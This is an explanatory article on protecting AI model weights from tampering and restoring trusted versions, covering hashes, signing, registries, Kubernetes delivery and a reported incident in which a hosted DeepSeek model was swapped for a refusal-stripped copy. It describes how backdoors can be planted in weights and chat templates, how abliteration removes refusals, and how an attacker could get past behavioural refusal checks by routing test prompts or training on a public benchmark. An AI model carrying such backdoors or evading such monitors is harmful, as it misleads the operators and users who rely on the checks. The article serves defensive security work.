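# Secure model storage and version control: detecting tampering with AI models and restoring a trusted version

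## How a stored model can be altered, and what recovery requires

Secure model storage protects the files of an AI model against unauthorised change. Version control keeps dated copies of those files so that an organisation can restore an earlier version. Both practices are decades old in ordinary software, but they are harder to apply to AI models because the files are very large and the model's behaviour is determined by its weights, which are numbers learned in training that nobody can read. Tampering means any unauthorised change to the weights or to the files that a server loads with them.

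### The files of a model

A language model is stored on disk as a folder of files. PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-7B Files* lists the files for a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Four files of 3.3 to 3.7 gigabytes each hold the weights. The other files add up to about 11 megabytes, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. A 680-byte configuration file records the dimensions of the network, and an index records which weight file holds each part of it. Most of the remaining bytes belong to the tokenizer, the rules for splitting text into the numbered fragments, called tokens, that a language model works on.

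Safetensors is a widely used format for model weights, specified by Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models. Each file starts with a short text header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors*, the format exists to store weights safely "as opposed to pickle", an older Python format whose files can run code as soon as someone loads them.

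A chat model also needs a chat template, which turns a conversation into the single string of text the model expects, with control tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models built on the same base that use different control tokens; either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. Templates are written in Jinja, which Hugging Face's *Template writing* says allows Python-like code. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the template is a small program that the server runs on every request.

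Some folders carry more code than that. The repository in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp* has one directory for building prompts and another for converting and running the weights. Other models rely on code outside their folders. vLLM is an open-source program that serves models, and its set-up guide *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* notes that this model ships without a Jinja template and that a vLLM option takes the template's place. An operator who protects only the model's folder therefore leaves out code that affects the model's behaviour, because that code is in a separate software package with its own updates.

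### From training storage to server memory

When Google announced a library for signing models, it described at least three stages in building an AI application. One team trains a large general model, a second fine-tunes it for a task, and a third builds it into a product. These teams often belong to different companies, and they pass the model along through hubs, which are repositories for storing models. Each handover creates another copy that a different group of people can modify.

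The first copy of a model sits in training storage. Researchers, the accounts that run training jobs, and the machines' administrators can all write to that storage. If the developer rents its computers, the provider's staff can too. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a design for recording a model's history from data to deployment, treats compute providers, hubs and model producers as possible attackers. It includes producers because they may have reasons to misstate what went into the model.

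The files go from training storage to a registry, a service that stores and distributes versions of a model. Maintainers with an upload key can write to the registry, as can the automated release process, the registry's operator and anyone who steals credentials from one of them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production infrastructure and accessed several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Developers usually publish weights at full precision, and volunteers make the compressed versions that many people run. As a result, Fogel and colleagues observe, users end up trusting redistributors they have never checked.

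Finally, a server copies the files to its own disk and loads them into the memory of its graphics processors. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the files total roughly 511 gigabytes, and vLLM allows an hour for the first load. The deployment team and anyone with administrator rights on the machine or the cluster have write access at this stage. After loading, the server works from memory, so a change to the files on disk has no effect until the next load. Correct files on disk also do not prove that the weights in memory match them.

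### What an attacker can change

The crudest method is to replace the whole model. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced a DeepSeek model on the hosting company's servers in November 2026 but left the chat template, tokenizer and serving configuration unchanged. An attacker can sometimes replace a model without access to the victim's storage. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an outsider can re-register an abandoned account name on a model hub and recreate the old path to a model. Software that fetches the model by name alone then downloads whatever the new owner put there.

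An attacker can also keep the model and edit a few of its weights. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) did this to Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters, to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a secret trigger appears in the input. Changing about 5,600 parameters (0.0002% of the total) was enough to make the model print a fixed marker when it received the trigger, and the search for these changes took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary test prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked. A quick spot check would therefore have missed the tampering, though eight prompts are too few to show that the two models agree on all harmless inputs, and Tanveer does not claim that they do.

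An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and alter something stored with them. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to chat templates, which inserted a hidden instruction into the prompt whenever a chosen phrase appeared. Some file formats also store the model's computation graph, the list of operations that use the weights. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors in that graph and notes that a checksum over the weights alone cannot detect them. Any check therefore has to cover every file the server loads.

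Comparing a stored model with the original cannot reveal poisoned training data. The attacker slips bad examples into the data before the weights exist, so the original model was itself trained on them.

### Why a changed weight file is hard to notice

When a programmer changes code, a colleague can read which lines were added or removed, but changes to a model's weights can't be reviewed this way. In the record of one upload, Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, the configuration file appears as 31 added lines and each of the six weight files as only three. Git, the version-control program behind such records, handles huge files poorly, so an extension stores their contents on another server and leaves a short text pointer in each file's place. Those pointers are the three lines in the record. For one 5.23-gigabyte file, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3 / model-00001-of-000163.safetensors*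 shows a 135-byte pointer and says the file is "too big to display". Displaying it would not help much, because a model is what Google calls "an uninspectable collection of weights".

A model's behavior can change without any change to the files stored alongside its weights, as legitimate updates show. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026 and updated it in October. According to vLLM, the update changed only the weights and left the architecture, configuration, tokenizer and server start command the same. DeepSeek reports that the model's score on one benchmark of agent tasks rose from 31.2 to 42.3. An operator who compared only the readable files in the two folders would not detect this update, or a hostile change to the weights alone.

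Researchers have begun to look for tampering in a model's weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to compare a fine-tuned model with its base and write a one-page summary of the tokens that the change affected most. A language model that read the summary flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and only 7 of 320 clean ones. But it found none of 48 backdoors that came as adapters, small add-on matrices that many teams use in place of full fine-tuning, and none of 12 that changed a single character of a web address. The tested models had 270 million parameters, about a two-thousandth of the number in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's main network. Tanveer built a scanner that can work without a reference copy. It correctly labelled four of five tampered models, but it also marked all 17 clean ones as suspicious, so it could not clear a model for use.

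Bulut got better results, 46 of 47 and 41 of the 48 adapters, from a test that needs little computation. It ran the base model and the update on the same six tasks and compared their outputs. Both of Bulut's methods need a base model that the reviewer already trusts. Judging a weight file on its own remains unreliable, and in practice reviewers nearly always have to compare it with an earlier copy or a record of one.

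### Hashes, signatures, encryption and version histories

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a string of 64 characters. For the word "hello" the string begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Large files are just as sensitive to small changes. The hash of the DeepSeek-V3 file above begins b933b099, and changing any one of the file's billions of bytes would change it. No known method can find a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

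A matching hash proves only that a file is identical to the one used to compute the reference hash. If an operator stores a weight file and a text file containing its hash in the same folder, an intruder who gains write access to that folder can replace the weights, compute the new file's hash and overwrite the text file. The next check will then pass. Tanveer writes that the worth of a checksum depends on how the expected value "is authenticated". The reference hash must either be signed or be stored where the intruder cannot write, such as on a separate system with separate credentials.

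A digital signature uses a pair of keys: a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer gives to everyone who needs to check the signature. Sigstore's *model_signing* library hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signing format, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, uses one signature to cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer. The intruder can still swap the weights and rewrite the manifest to match, but cannot produce a valid signature for the new manifest without the private key.

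Signing a model does not fully protect it. An intruder who steals the private key can sign anything, and one who can replace the public key on the server can make a forged signature pass. Signatures also help only if someone checks them, so Google wants them checked when a model enters a hub, when a team picks it for deployment and when it is used in another training run. A valid signature identifies who approved the files and shows that they have not changed since, but it does not establish that the model behaves well.

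Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. It guards mainly against theft, because someone who copies an encrypted weight file from a backup can't use it without the key. Its protection against tampering depends on the method. With some common methods, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted file. If that bit is the sign of a weight, 0.5 becomes −0.5 without an error. Authenticated encryption adds a check value that depends on the key, so decryption fails if anyone has altered the file. An intruder without the key can still delete the file or replace it with an older encrypted version. The server must decrypt the model to run it, so an intruder who controls the server can usually decrypt it too.

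A version history records each change to a set of files, with its date and author, and keeps the earlier contents. Suppose an entry for 3 March shows that a release team account changed a weight file, giving it a new hash. If the team made no release that day, something is wrong, and the version to restore is the one from before 3 March. But the history only covers changes made through the version control system. Someone who edits the copy on a server's disk leaves no entry, and an administrator of the registry may be able to rewrite the entries.

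### Four conditions for a rollback

A rollback puts an earlier version back into service. After tampering, it succeeds only if four things hold:

1. Someone notices the change.
2. The operator can bound its date, with a last moment when the model was certainly intact and a first moment when it was certainly not.
3. An intact copy from before the change exists.
4. The operator can put that copy back into service and check it.

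The conditions depend on one another. Suppose an operator copies the model every night, keeps the last seven copies and compares hashes once a week. If an intruder changes the weights just after one comparison, the operator finds out a week later, when all seven copies hold the altered file. The operator would still have an intact copy if they had checked every day or kept copies for a month. The date of the change also determines which of the model's answers users should distrust.

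The fourth condition is easy to underrate. Moving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash over a network link of ten gigabits per second takes about seven minutes, before loading begins. The restored weights also need their matching configuration, tokenizer and template. DeepSeek has made recovery simple for its own model by keeping the September version available under a separate name. Operators can go back from the October version by changing the name in the start command.

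To check a freshly started model, vLLM suggests asking it for 17 × 19, which is 323. A correct answer confirms that the server works, but a tampered model would very likely give the same answer. To learn which version was restored, the operator has to compare the hashes of the restored files with a reference that the intruder could not reach.

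## A hosted model replaced for 53 hours: Prime Intellect, November 2026

In November 2026 an intruder replaced a language model that Prime Intellect was running for paying customers. For 53 hours and 11 minutes, requests went to an altered copy that refused almost nothing. Prime Intellect rents out computing power and runs open AI models for app developers. Palazzolo reports in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* that an equity financing in July valued the company at $1 billion.

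The model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has 552 billion parameters according to DeepSeek (2026). Running it takes many expensive graphics processors, so many developers pay a host to run it for them. They send a prompt to an internet address, called an endpoint, and the host's machines send back an answer. Developers never see the model's files, so they have to trust that the answer came from the model named on the endpoint.

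### The replacement and the return

Prime Intellect published its account on 19 November as security advisory PI-SA-2026-001. The intruder's copy was in service from 01:24 UTC on 8 November until 06:35 UTC on 10 November. It replaced "a deployment behind" the endpoint. A deployment is one running installation of a model, and a host can spread an endpoint's requests over several deployments. Some customers may therefore have received answers from the original model throughout.

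Because the intruder left the tokenizer, chat template and serving configuration alone, the copy received prompts in the format it had learned in training.

Faisal (2026) writes in a news report, *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, that traffic began moving back to the original model at 05:38 UTC on 10 November, so the changeover took 57 minutes. Faisal also reports that the endpoint has served no requests since 03:07 UTC on 13 November, after the company took the cluster (the group of linked machines that ran the model) out of service.

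The evidence about the intruder's level of access is weaker. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many competing hosts, emailed the affected customers. One of them, a developer known as Theo who works on the app T3 Chat, posted the email publicly. Faisal quotes it as stating that "an attacker with administrative access made the swap". Neither the advisory nor OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) mentions administrative access, though the latter, a public post from 22 November, is about a different problem, hosts that had let customers' prompts leak. The claim is plausible because replacing a running model normally requires broad control of the servers, but it comes from one reposted email.

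Prime Intellect has not disclosed how the intruder got in, how many requests the altered copy answered or how anyone noticed the replacement. Faisal writes that the swap "came to light through OpenRouter", but that is how the public learned of it. The company has also not said whether the endpoint normally ran DeepSeek's September weights or the October update. Its investigation is still open.

The company says it found no evidence that prompts or answers were recorded or left the cluster, or that the intruder reached other models or systems. The intruder had installed a proxy, a program that relays requests between customers and a model. According to the company, investigators recovered every version of the proxy, examined the disks and memory of every machine involved, and have records of the processes in the intruder's sessions. It says they found nothing in this material that reads or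 transfers the content of requests. No outside investigator has published a confirmation of these findings, and someone with administrative access can often alter records kept on the same machines.

### Copies with their refusals removed

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Prime Intellect calls the intruder's copy "abliterated", a common term for a model modified to reduce or remove this behaviour. The usual method takes little computation. The user runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and records its internal activity on each. The average difference in activity between the two sets gives a pattern that accompanies refusal. The user then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. The model keeps most of what it has learned, because the edit removes one pattern and involves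 no new training. The advisory does not identify the method used on this copy.

Making such a copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is legal in itself. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, modify and run them. Altered copies of open models are easy to find. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers had tagged with terms such as "abliterated" and "uncensored". They had 22 million downloads in 30 days. Because the count relies on publishers' labels and the downloads include automated ones, these figures are a poor guide to how many people are involved.

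The intruder therefore needed access to the servers but no skill in machine learning. Tanveer had to search for the right parameters to plant a backdoor in Phi-2, whereas this intruder could take a finished model from a public site. Investigators can also identify a public copy more easily, by comparing the hashes of the files on the server with those of published models.

### Why capability tests did not reveal the change

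Prime Intellect later ran two capability tests and three refusal tests on the altered weights. The capability tests were GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and τ-bench, which measures how well a model uses tools and follows rules while serving a simulated customer. The company reports that results on both were unaffected, but it has published no scores, so there may have been small differences. Faisal calls the scores identical, which the advisory does not support.

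The refusal tests use requests that a model with safety training should mostly decline. On JailbreakBench, refusals fell from 98 of 100 prompts to 1. On StrongREJECT they fell from 304 of 313 to 2, and on HarmBench from 198 of 240 to none. Across all three, the original model refused 600 of 653 prompts and the altered copy refused 3.

The altered copy still had the original's knowledge of science and skill with tools, so neither a science exam nor a tool-use test could distinguish it from the original. A customer who ran either test during those 53 hours would have concluded that the service was healthy.

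Capability tests can catch some other substitutions. If a host saves money by serving a much smaller model under the name of a large one, scores on hard questions will usually fall. The tests can also distinguish between untampered versions of the same model. vLLM notes that DeepSeek reports its October update raised the model's score without tools from 36.8 to 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. A host still serving the September weights would probably score lower on that exam. An operator who wants to detect tampering has to decide which changes matter and then pick tests that would reveal them.

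### A refusal check on a live endpoint

A behavioural check sends prompts to the running service and compares the answers with those the original model would give, without needing access to the files. This is useful when an intruder may have sent traffic to a second model server and left the original files in place, because a hash comparison would then find nothing wrong. Prime Intellect has not said what the intruder's proxy did, so it is unclear whether this happened here.

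The altered copy refused so much less often than the original that even a tiny check would have caught it. Suppose an operator sends the endpoint five random prompts from JailbreakBench and raises an alarm if the model refuses fewer than three. This check can either raise a false alarm on the original model or miss the altered copy.

A false alarm occurs when the original model is running but fails to refuse at least three of the five prompts. At the measured rate, it fails to refuse any one prompt with probability 0.02. There are ten ways to choose which three of the five answers are the failures, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five:

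10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.0000776

That is about one false alarm in 12,900 runs. A miss occurs when the altered copy is running but happens to refuse three or more of the prompts, each with probability 0.01:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985

That is about one miss in 101,500 runs. An operator who ran the check every hour would send 120 prompts a day and get a false alarm about once every year and a half, on average. If all requests were going to the altered copy, an hourly check would almost certainly have raised an alarm by 02:24 UTC on 8 November, more than two days before traffic began to return to the original.

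The choice of prompts makes a large difference. The table applies the same rule to each of the company's refusal tests. The rule uses five prompts and raises an alarm if the model refuses fewer than three.

| Prompts drawn from | Original model's refusal rate | Altered copy's refusal rate | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98% | 1% | 1 in 12,900 runs | 1 in 101,500 runs |
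| StrongREJECT | 97.1% | 0.6% | 1 in 4,400 runs | 1 in 387,000 runs |
| HarmBench | 82.5% | 0% | 1 in 25 runs | No estimate, as the copy refused none |

An hourly check using HarmBench prompts would raise a false alarm about once a day, because the original model answers too many of them, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. An operator could still use these prompts with a stricter rule, such as raising an alarm only when the model refuses none of the five. A false alarm would then occur about once in 6,100 runs.

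All these figures assume that the five answers are independent, which is only roughly true. If the original model always fails on the same two JailbreakBench prompts, a draw of five different prompts can never include three failures, and the false alarm in the example cannot happen. But a single fault can affect all five answers. An overloaded server might return five error messages, or the program that sorts answers into refusals and non-refusals might misclassify a new style of polite refusal. Such faults would probably cause more false alarms than the formula predicts. The operator should have a person read the five answers before shutting anything down.

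The check is also weaker if only one of several deployments has changed. If the endpoint assigns requests at random and half reach the altered copy, the model appears to refuse 49.5 per cent of the prompts, and each run has about a 51 per cent chance of raising an alarm. Hourly checks would still find the problem within a few hours. If only a tenth of requests reach the altered copy, the chance per run drops to 1.3 per cent, and 53 hourly checks would have only about an even chance of catching it. The host can avoid this by sending the prompts to each deployment separately, but a customer usually can't because the endpoint doesn't show which deployment answered.

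### How an attacker could pass the check

JailbreakBench is public, so an attacker can prepare for it. They could train the altered copy to refuse those 100 prompts and leave its other behaviour unchanged. They could also put a program in front of the model that recognises the test prompts and sends them to the original, while sending all other requests to the copy. Either method would make the error rates in the table meaningless, because the altered copy would pass nearly every time. The intruder at Prime Intellect did have a proxy in a suitable position, but according to the company, no version of it read the content of requests, so it could not have picked out test prompts.

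The operator's best response is to write new prompts, keep them secret, replace them regularly and send them from accounts that look like ordinary customers. The operator then has to measure the original model's refusal rate on the new prompts, because the error rates are sensitive to it. If the original refuses 93 per cent of them instead of 98, false alarms rise from one in 12,900 runs to about one in 325.

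Secret prompts that test refusals only help against an attacker who wants the model to refuse less. A copy altered to contain a hidden backdoor or to recommend a particular company's products can still refuse harmful requests exactly as the original does. Comparing outputs on a range of ordinary tasks, as Bulut did, covers more kinds of change, but for a model of this size it requires paying for a second large set of processors to run the trusted copy, at least during each test.

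Some hosts offer evidence from the hardware instead. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes machines that run a model in a protected area of the processor and sign a certificate identifying the code running there. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software compares the certificate with a published fingerprint of the code. This identifies the model only if the certificate also covers the weights, either directly or through code that checks them before loading.

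Two incidents from the same month illustrate the limits. Attackers breached a server that one host, Phala, had left in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another host, NEAR AI, attackers ran their own code between 6 and 8 November through an administrative function of SGLang, the program that served its models. NEAR AI had never set the password that guards such functions, and a bug in its own proxy let outside requests through. Volunteer reviewers had pointed out the missing password in August. Miller attributes the breach to a flaw in code inside the protected area, and a certificate can correctly identify a program that has a serious flaw.

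OpenRouter is well placed to run behavioural checks because it sends requests for the same model to several hosts and could compare their answers. In its post of 22 November, it announced regular tests for leaked prompts and checks on whether hosts forward requests to third parties, but no test of which model is answering. It had already dropped three hosts and removed 125 endpoints from its list of those eligible for zero data retention, a promise not to keep customers' requests.

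### The recovery

Prime Intellect's recovery went fairly well, judged by the four conditions for a rollback. Someone noticed the change, since traffic began to return after just over 52 hours. Other hosts don't know who noticed or how, so they cannot tell whether a routine check caught it or a customer complained about a strange answer.

The company could also say to the minute when the replacement began and ended. It has not said where the times come from, but records of which processes ran on which machines would show when a new model server started. Knowing the exact times spared customers a good deal of work, because they had to distrust just over two days of answers instead of the nine they would have had to distrust if the company had known only that the model was intact on 1 November.

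An intact copy was easy to find because DeepSeek publishes the original weights on Hugging Face. If an intruder had overwritten a customer's fine-tuned model that existed only on the host's cluster, the customer would have had no copy to restore.

Returning the original model to service took less than an hour by Faisal's times, but the company has not explained how it verified the restored weights. A signature check before loading would have rejected the altered copy, provided the intruder could not switch the check off. Restoring the weights does not remove an intruder. The reported times suggest that the endpoint kept serving requests for almost three days after the original model returned, apparently from the same cluster, before the company shut the cluster down. Prime Intellect reports no second replacement and may have locked the intruder out by then, but if it had not, the intruder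 could have replaced the model again. Restoring onto clean machines with new credentials is safer, even if it keeps the service offline longer.

A rollback could not undo the answers customers had already received. The company contacted everyone affected and advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review their outputs from the period. This group would include a public chat app with no filter of its own, because its users could have obtained instructions that the original model would have withheld. A developer who used the model only to summarise invoices has less reason to worry, though two capability tests cannot rule out every other difference between the two models.

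Customers have to do the review themselves because Prime Intellect does not log requests on its endpoints. That policy protects privacy, and it meant the intruder found no archive of past conversations there, but it also leaves the company with no stored answers to examine. Customers who saved their prompts can send them to the original model and look for cases where it refuses and the altered copy complied. Those who saved neither prompts nor answers have nothing to review.

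## Keeping model weights separate from container images

Many companies run their model servers in containers. The server program comes from a container image, which is a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs to run. An operator can put the model's weights in that image or store them separately. Storing them separately lets the operator give one group write access to the program and another group write access to the weights, and restore either one alone. It also creates a risk of pairing a program with the wrong weights.

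Most tools for keeping model weights separate from container images work with Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across a group of machines called nodes. Kubernetes starts containers in pods, each made up of one or more containers that run on the same node and can share files. The operator describes each pod in a text file, the pod specification, which names the images to run.

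### Three ways to deliver the weights

An all-in-one image contains both the server program and the weights. In *Dissecting LLM Container Cold-Start*, a post on a Microsoft blog, robcronin (2026) measured an 8.7-gigabyte image that holds a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The weights take up 4.9 gigabytes, and the rest is system software. Any security patch to that software requires a new image, even though the weights have not changed.

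If the server downloads the model at start-up, the image holds only the program. The Amazon Web Services guide *Decoupling model artifacts from container image* describes the usual arrangement, in which a small helper container runs before the server and copies the model from a bucket, a named area of cloud storage, to a disk that both containers share. The team can then update or roll back the model without rebuilding the image, and can control access to the bucket separately. But it has to write and maintain the download step, including what happens when a download fails halfway.

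This method's weakness is that a bucket's address does not fix its contents. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) examined KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes. KServe's download component fetches whatever files are at the address and does not check them against any reference. If an intruder replaces the files in the bucket, the next pod to start will serve the replacements.

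The third method uses an OCI artifact, a bundle of files kept in the same kind of registry as container images but not runnable as one. OCI is the Open Container Initiative, which defines the formats. Kubernetes downloads the artifact to the node and mounts it as a folder inside the server's container.

Red Hat recommends a compromise called ModelCar, a container image containing only model files, in a folder named /models. It is separate from the server's image but uses the same format, so older systems can handle it. KServe runs it as an extra container in the server's pod and links its folder into the server's container. For the link to work, KServe lets the containers in the pod see one another's processes, which separates them less strictly than a read-only mount would. Red Hat calls artifacts "arguably a better, more efficient choice for model storage" and offers ModelCar for compatibility.

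### How a manifest fixes the content of a model

An artifact has two parts: a manifest, which lists its files with the hash of each, and the files themselves, called layers. Qi, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads*, show a manifest for a small Qwen model. The post appeared on the website of Harbor, an open-source registry, and its authors maintain several of the tools it describes. The manifest has these entries:

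| Entry | Size in bytes | SHA-256 digest begins |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | 301 | d5815835 |
| Weights, first file | 4,294,967,296 | 3f907c1a |
| Weights, second file | 5,018,536,960 | 6d923539 |
| Model configuration | 106 | a5378e56 |
| Code | 394 | 15da0921 |
| Documentation | 23,040 | 5e236ec3 |

(The sizes are probably illustrative. A model with half a billion parameters normally needs about one gigabyte.)

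A digest is a hash plus the name of the method that produced it. The registry stores each layer under its digest, which is called content-addressed storage. The manifest is also a file, so it has its own digest, which identifies the exact content of the whole model. Docker's software for running models uses the manifest's digest as the model's identifier.

Suppose an attacker changes one number in the first weight file. The file's digest no longer begins 3f907c1a, so it doesn't match the manifest. The attacker can write a new manifest that lists the new digest, but this changes the manifest's own digest. A server that requests the original manifest by digest will reject the altered model, provided its software checks what it receives.

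KitOps, an open-source packaging tool, computes the hash of each layer on every download, compares it with the manifest, and refuses to unpack the model if any hash doesn't match. This check is only as reliable as the hashes in the manifest. Under the Open Container Initiative's specification, a client can verify content from an insecure source if it received the content's digest (its hash) securely.

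An attacker may not need to upload any weights to tamper with a model. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024), the design document for mounting artifacts, specifies that the node merges all layers into one folder. If two layers contain a file with the same name, the later layer's copy replaces the earlier one. An attacker could therefore reuse the original weight layers and add a layer of a few kilobytes containing a different chat template, the small program in which Fogel and colleagues hid their backdoors. This would change the manifest's digest but not the weight layers' digests, so someone who compared only the latter would miss it.

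A digest also doesn't cover files that the packager left out. Qi and colleagues package their model with a tool called modctl, which selects files by patterns in a text file. The patterns in their customised example cover the weights, two configuration files and any Python code, but would miss a tokenizer file or a separate chat template. Red Hat's example script for building a ModelCar also skips templates saved as .jinja files. If the server gets an omitted file from somewhere else, the artifact's digest does not protect that file.

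### Why tags are not enough

People rarely type 64-character digests and instead use tags, which are readable labels such as "v1" or "latest" that the registry links to a manifest. According to the Kubernetes documentation, tags can be moved to different images, while digests are fixed. Anyone with permission to upload can normally move a tag.

Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) describes an attack on 22 April 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to upload malicious images of KICS, a program that scans configuration files for security mistakes. The attacker moved five existing tags to the new images. These included "latest" and "v2.1.20", and most users would have taken the latter for a fixed version. The malicious program still scanned files, but it also sent the results, which often contain passwords, to the attacker.

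Docker noticed within about half an hour and later restored the repository to an image from 3 March. Anyone who had requested that image by digest would have kept getting it. Docker advises users to request images by digest from now on. It also advises them to delete the malicious images from their caches, because downloading a clean image does not remove a copy already saved. KICS is a program, not a model, but tags work the same way for both.

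On Kubernetes, a moved tag may take effect only after a delay. A running pod keeps the version it started with. When the pod restarts, the node looks up the tag again if the pull policy is "Always", but reuses any copy it already has if the policy is "IfNotPresent". Suppose an attacker moves a model's tag on Monday, and a busy service using "IfNotPresent" adds a new node on Thursday. The new node will serve the altered model while the old nodes still serve the original, even though nobody has edited the pod specification. A test that reaches an old node will not detect the change.

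### The Harbor toolchain from packaging to serving

Qi and colleagues describe how to get a model from a folder of files to a running server. An engineer runs modctl in the model's folder to build the artifact and upload it to Harbor. Harbor gives each account a role. In the post's example, the engineers who produce models may upload them, while the servers that run them may only download. Harbor can also lock tags so that nobody can move them, which would have blocked part of the KICS attack, but not the creation of two new tags. It logs every upload, download and deletion, which can help an operator work out when a change happened.

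Distribution becomes a problem when many nodes need the same large model. If 500 nodes each fetched a one-terabyte model from the registry, the registry would have to send 500 terabytes. A tool called Dragonfly splits the model into pieces, has different nodes fetch different pieces, and lets the nodes share them. Qi and colleagues report that nodes used 70 to 80 per cent of their available bandwidth this way. Harbor can also trigger Dragonfly to copy a model to chosen nodes before any server there needs it.

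The pod specification names the server's image and, separately, the artifact to mount. The example in the post mounts the weights read-only, but it identifies the server image by the tag "latest" and the model by the tag "v1". An operator who copied it unchanged would keep the weights separate from the image, but either tag could later point to different content. Replacing both tags with digests would prevent that.

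### Kubernetes image volumes

Kubernetes mounts an artifact through a feature called an image volume. Kubernetes (2024) introduced it in version 1.31 as an alpha feature, an early test version that operators have to switch on. It became a beta feature in version 1.33, released in April 2025. Kubernetes (2025) stated at the time that it was still off by default because some container runtimes, the programs that download images and start containers on each node, did not fully support it. Qi and colleagues, however, write that version 1.33 enabled it by default. According to Kliukovkin, version 1.35 was the first to do so.

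The feature reached general availability, the stage at which Kubernetes treats a feature as finished, in version 1.36, as Qi and colleagues had expected in March 2026. Kubernetes (2026) announced this on 22 April and listed models among the things developers can now package this way.

Not every cluster can use it yet, because nodes need containerd 2.1 or CRI-O 1.31, or a later version of either. *Model As OCI Artifacts*, from the documentation of KAITO, another open-source tool for running models on Kubernetes, describes containerd's support for artifacts as limited. Operators who use containerd can avoid this limitation by packing the weights in the ordinary image format and mounting that image, as Kliukovkin did. KAITO downloads its artifacts with a helper container, which works on older clusters but loses some of the security benefits.

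### What separation does for security

When weights and server images are packaged separately, an intruder who steals the account that builds the images cannot overwrite the weights. A malicious server program can still change the model's answers, for example by adding text to every prompt. Separation protects the server program more than it protects the weights, because the often numerous people and automated jobs that produce new weights no longer need permission to change the program that handles customers' data.

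If an attacker takes over the server program through a bug, read-only mounting prevents the program from altering the weights. With a start-up download, the files usually sit on a shared disk that other containers in the pod may be able to write to, so someone could change them after a check had passed. Neither arrangement stops an intruder who controls the whole cluster, because they can edit the pod specification to mount a different model.

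An image volume also allows a check before the server starts. Kubernetes can test every new pod specification against rules, such as "only use images from our own registry", and reject pods that break them. These rules can cover image volumes because the specification contains the artifact's address. When the address includes a digest, a rule can control exactly which files the node will load. Files downloaded at start-up arrive after Kubernetes has accepted the pod, so these rules cannot examine them.

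Kubernetes warned in KEP-4639 that operators' existing checks look for images in the list of containers and need an update to cover volumes too. In July 2026, Kliukovkin wrote that the common checking tools still required custom configuration for this. Until an operator adds it, a pod could pass a rule about approved registries and still mount weights from an unapproved one.

For models that stay in buckets, Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe compare each download's hash with the expected one and refuse to start the server if they differ. The project had not accepted the design when Kliukovkin published the study. In a test with 140 gigabytes, computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the time, while computing it afterwards added 53 per cent because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again.

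### Matching the program with the weights

The best argument for packaging the weights and the server in one image is that they always match, because the team deploys the same image it tested. When they are stored separately, an operator can combine the weights with an incompatible server. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has no chat template of its own and depends on an option in vLLM instead. An operator who rolled back to a vLLM version without that option would have no correct way to format prompts, even though the weights were intact.

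ModelCar gives a narrower guarantee because it keeps only the model's own files together. Red Hat (2025) expects this to make people less likely to forget a file when copying a model from a test system to a live one. But the server program is in a separate image and can still be the wrong version. Rebuilding the model image later could also package different weights, because Red Hat's example script downloads the model by name without specifying a version.

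Operators can also keep a program matched to its weights when the two are packaged separately, by writing both digests into one deployment record. This record can be the pod specification, kept in a version-control system such as Git. Restoring an earlier version of the record restores a program and weights that ran together before.

Keeping weights separate from container images makes it easier to undo a change to one while keeping a change to the other. Suppose a service runs program A with weights X. The team switches to weights Y in March and patches a security hole in April, which produces program B. In May it discovers that someone had tampered with Y before release. If each image contains both the program and the weights, the only stored image with X also contains the unpatched program A, so the team must either reopen the security hole or build a new image during an emergency. With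 separate packages, the team can mount X alongside program B within minutes if the files are nearby. It still has to test that pair, because the two have never run together.

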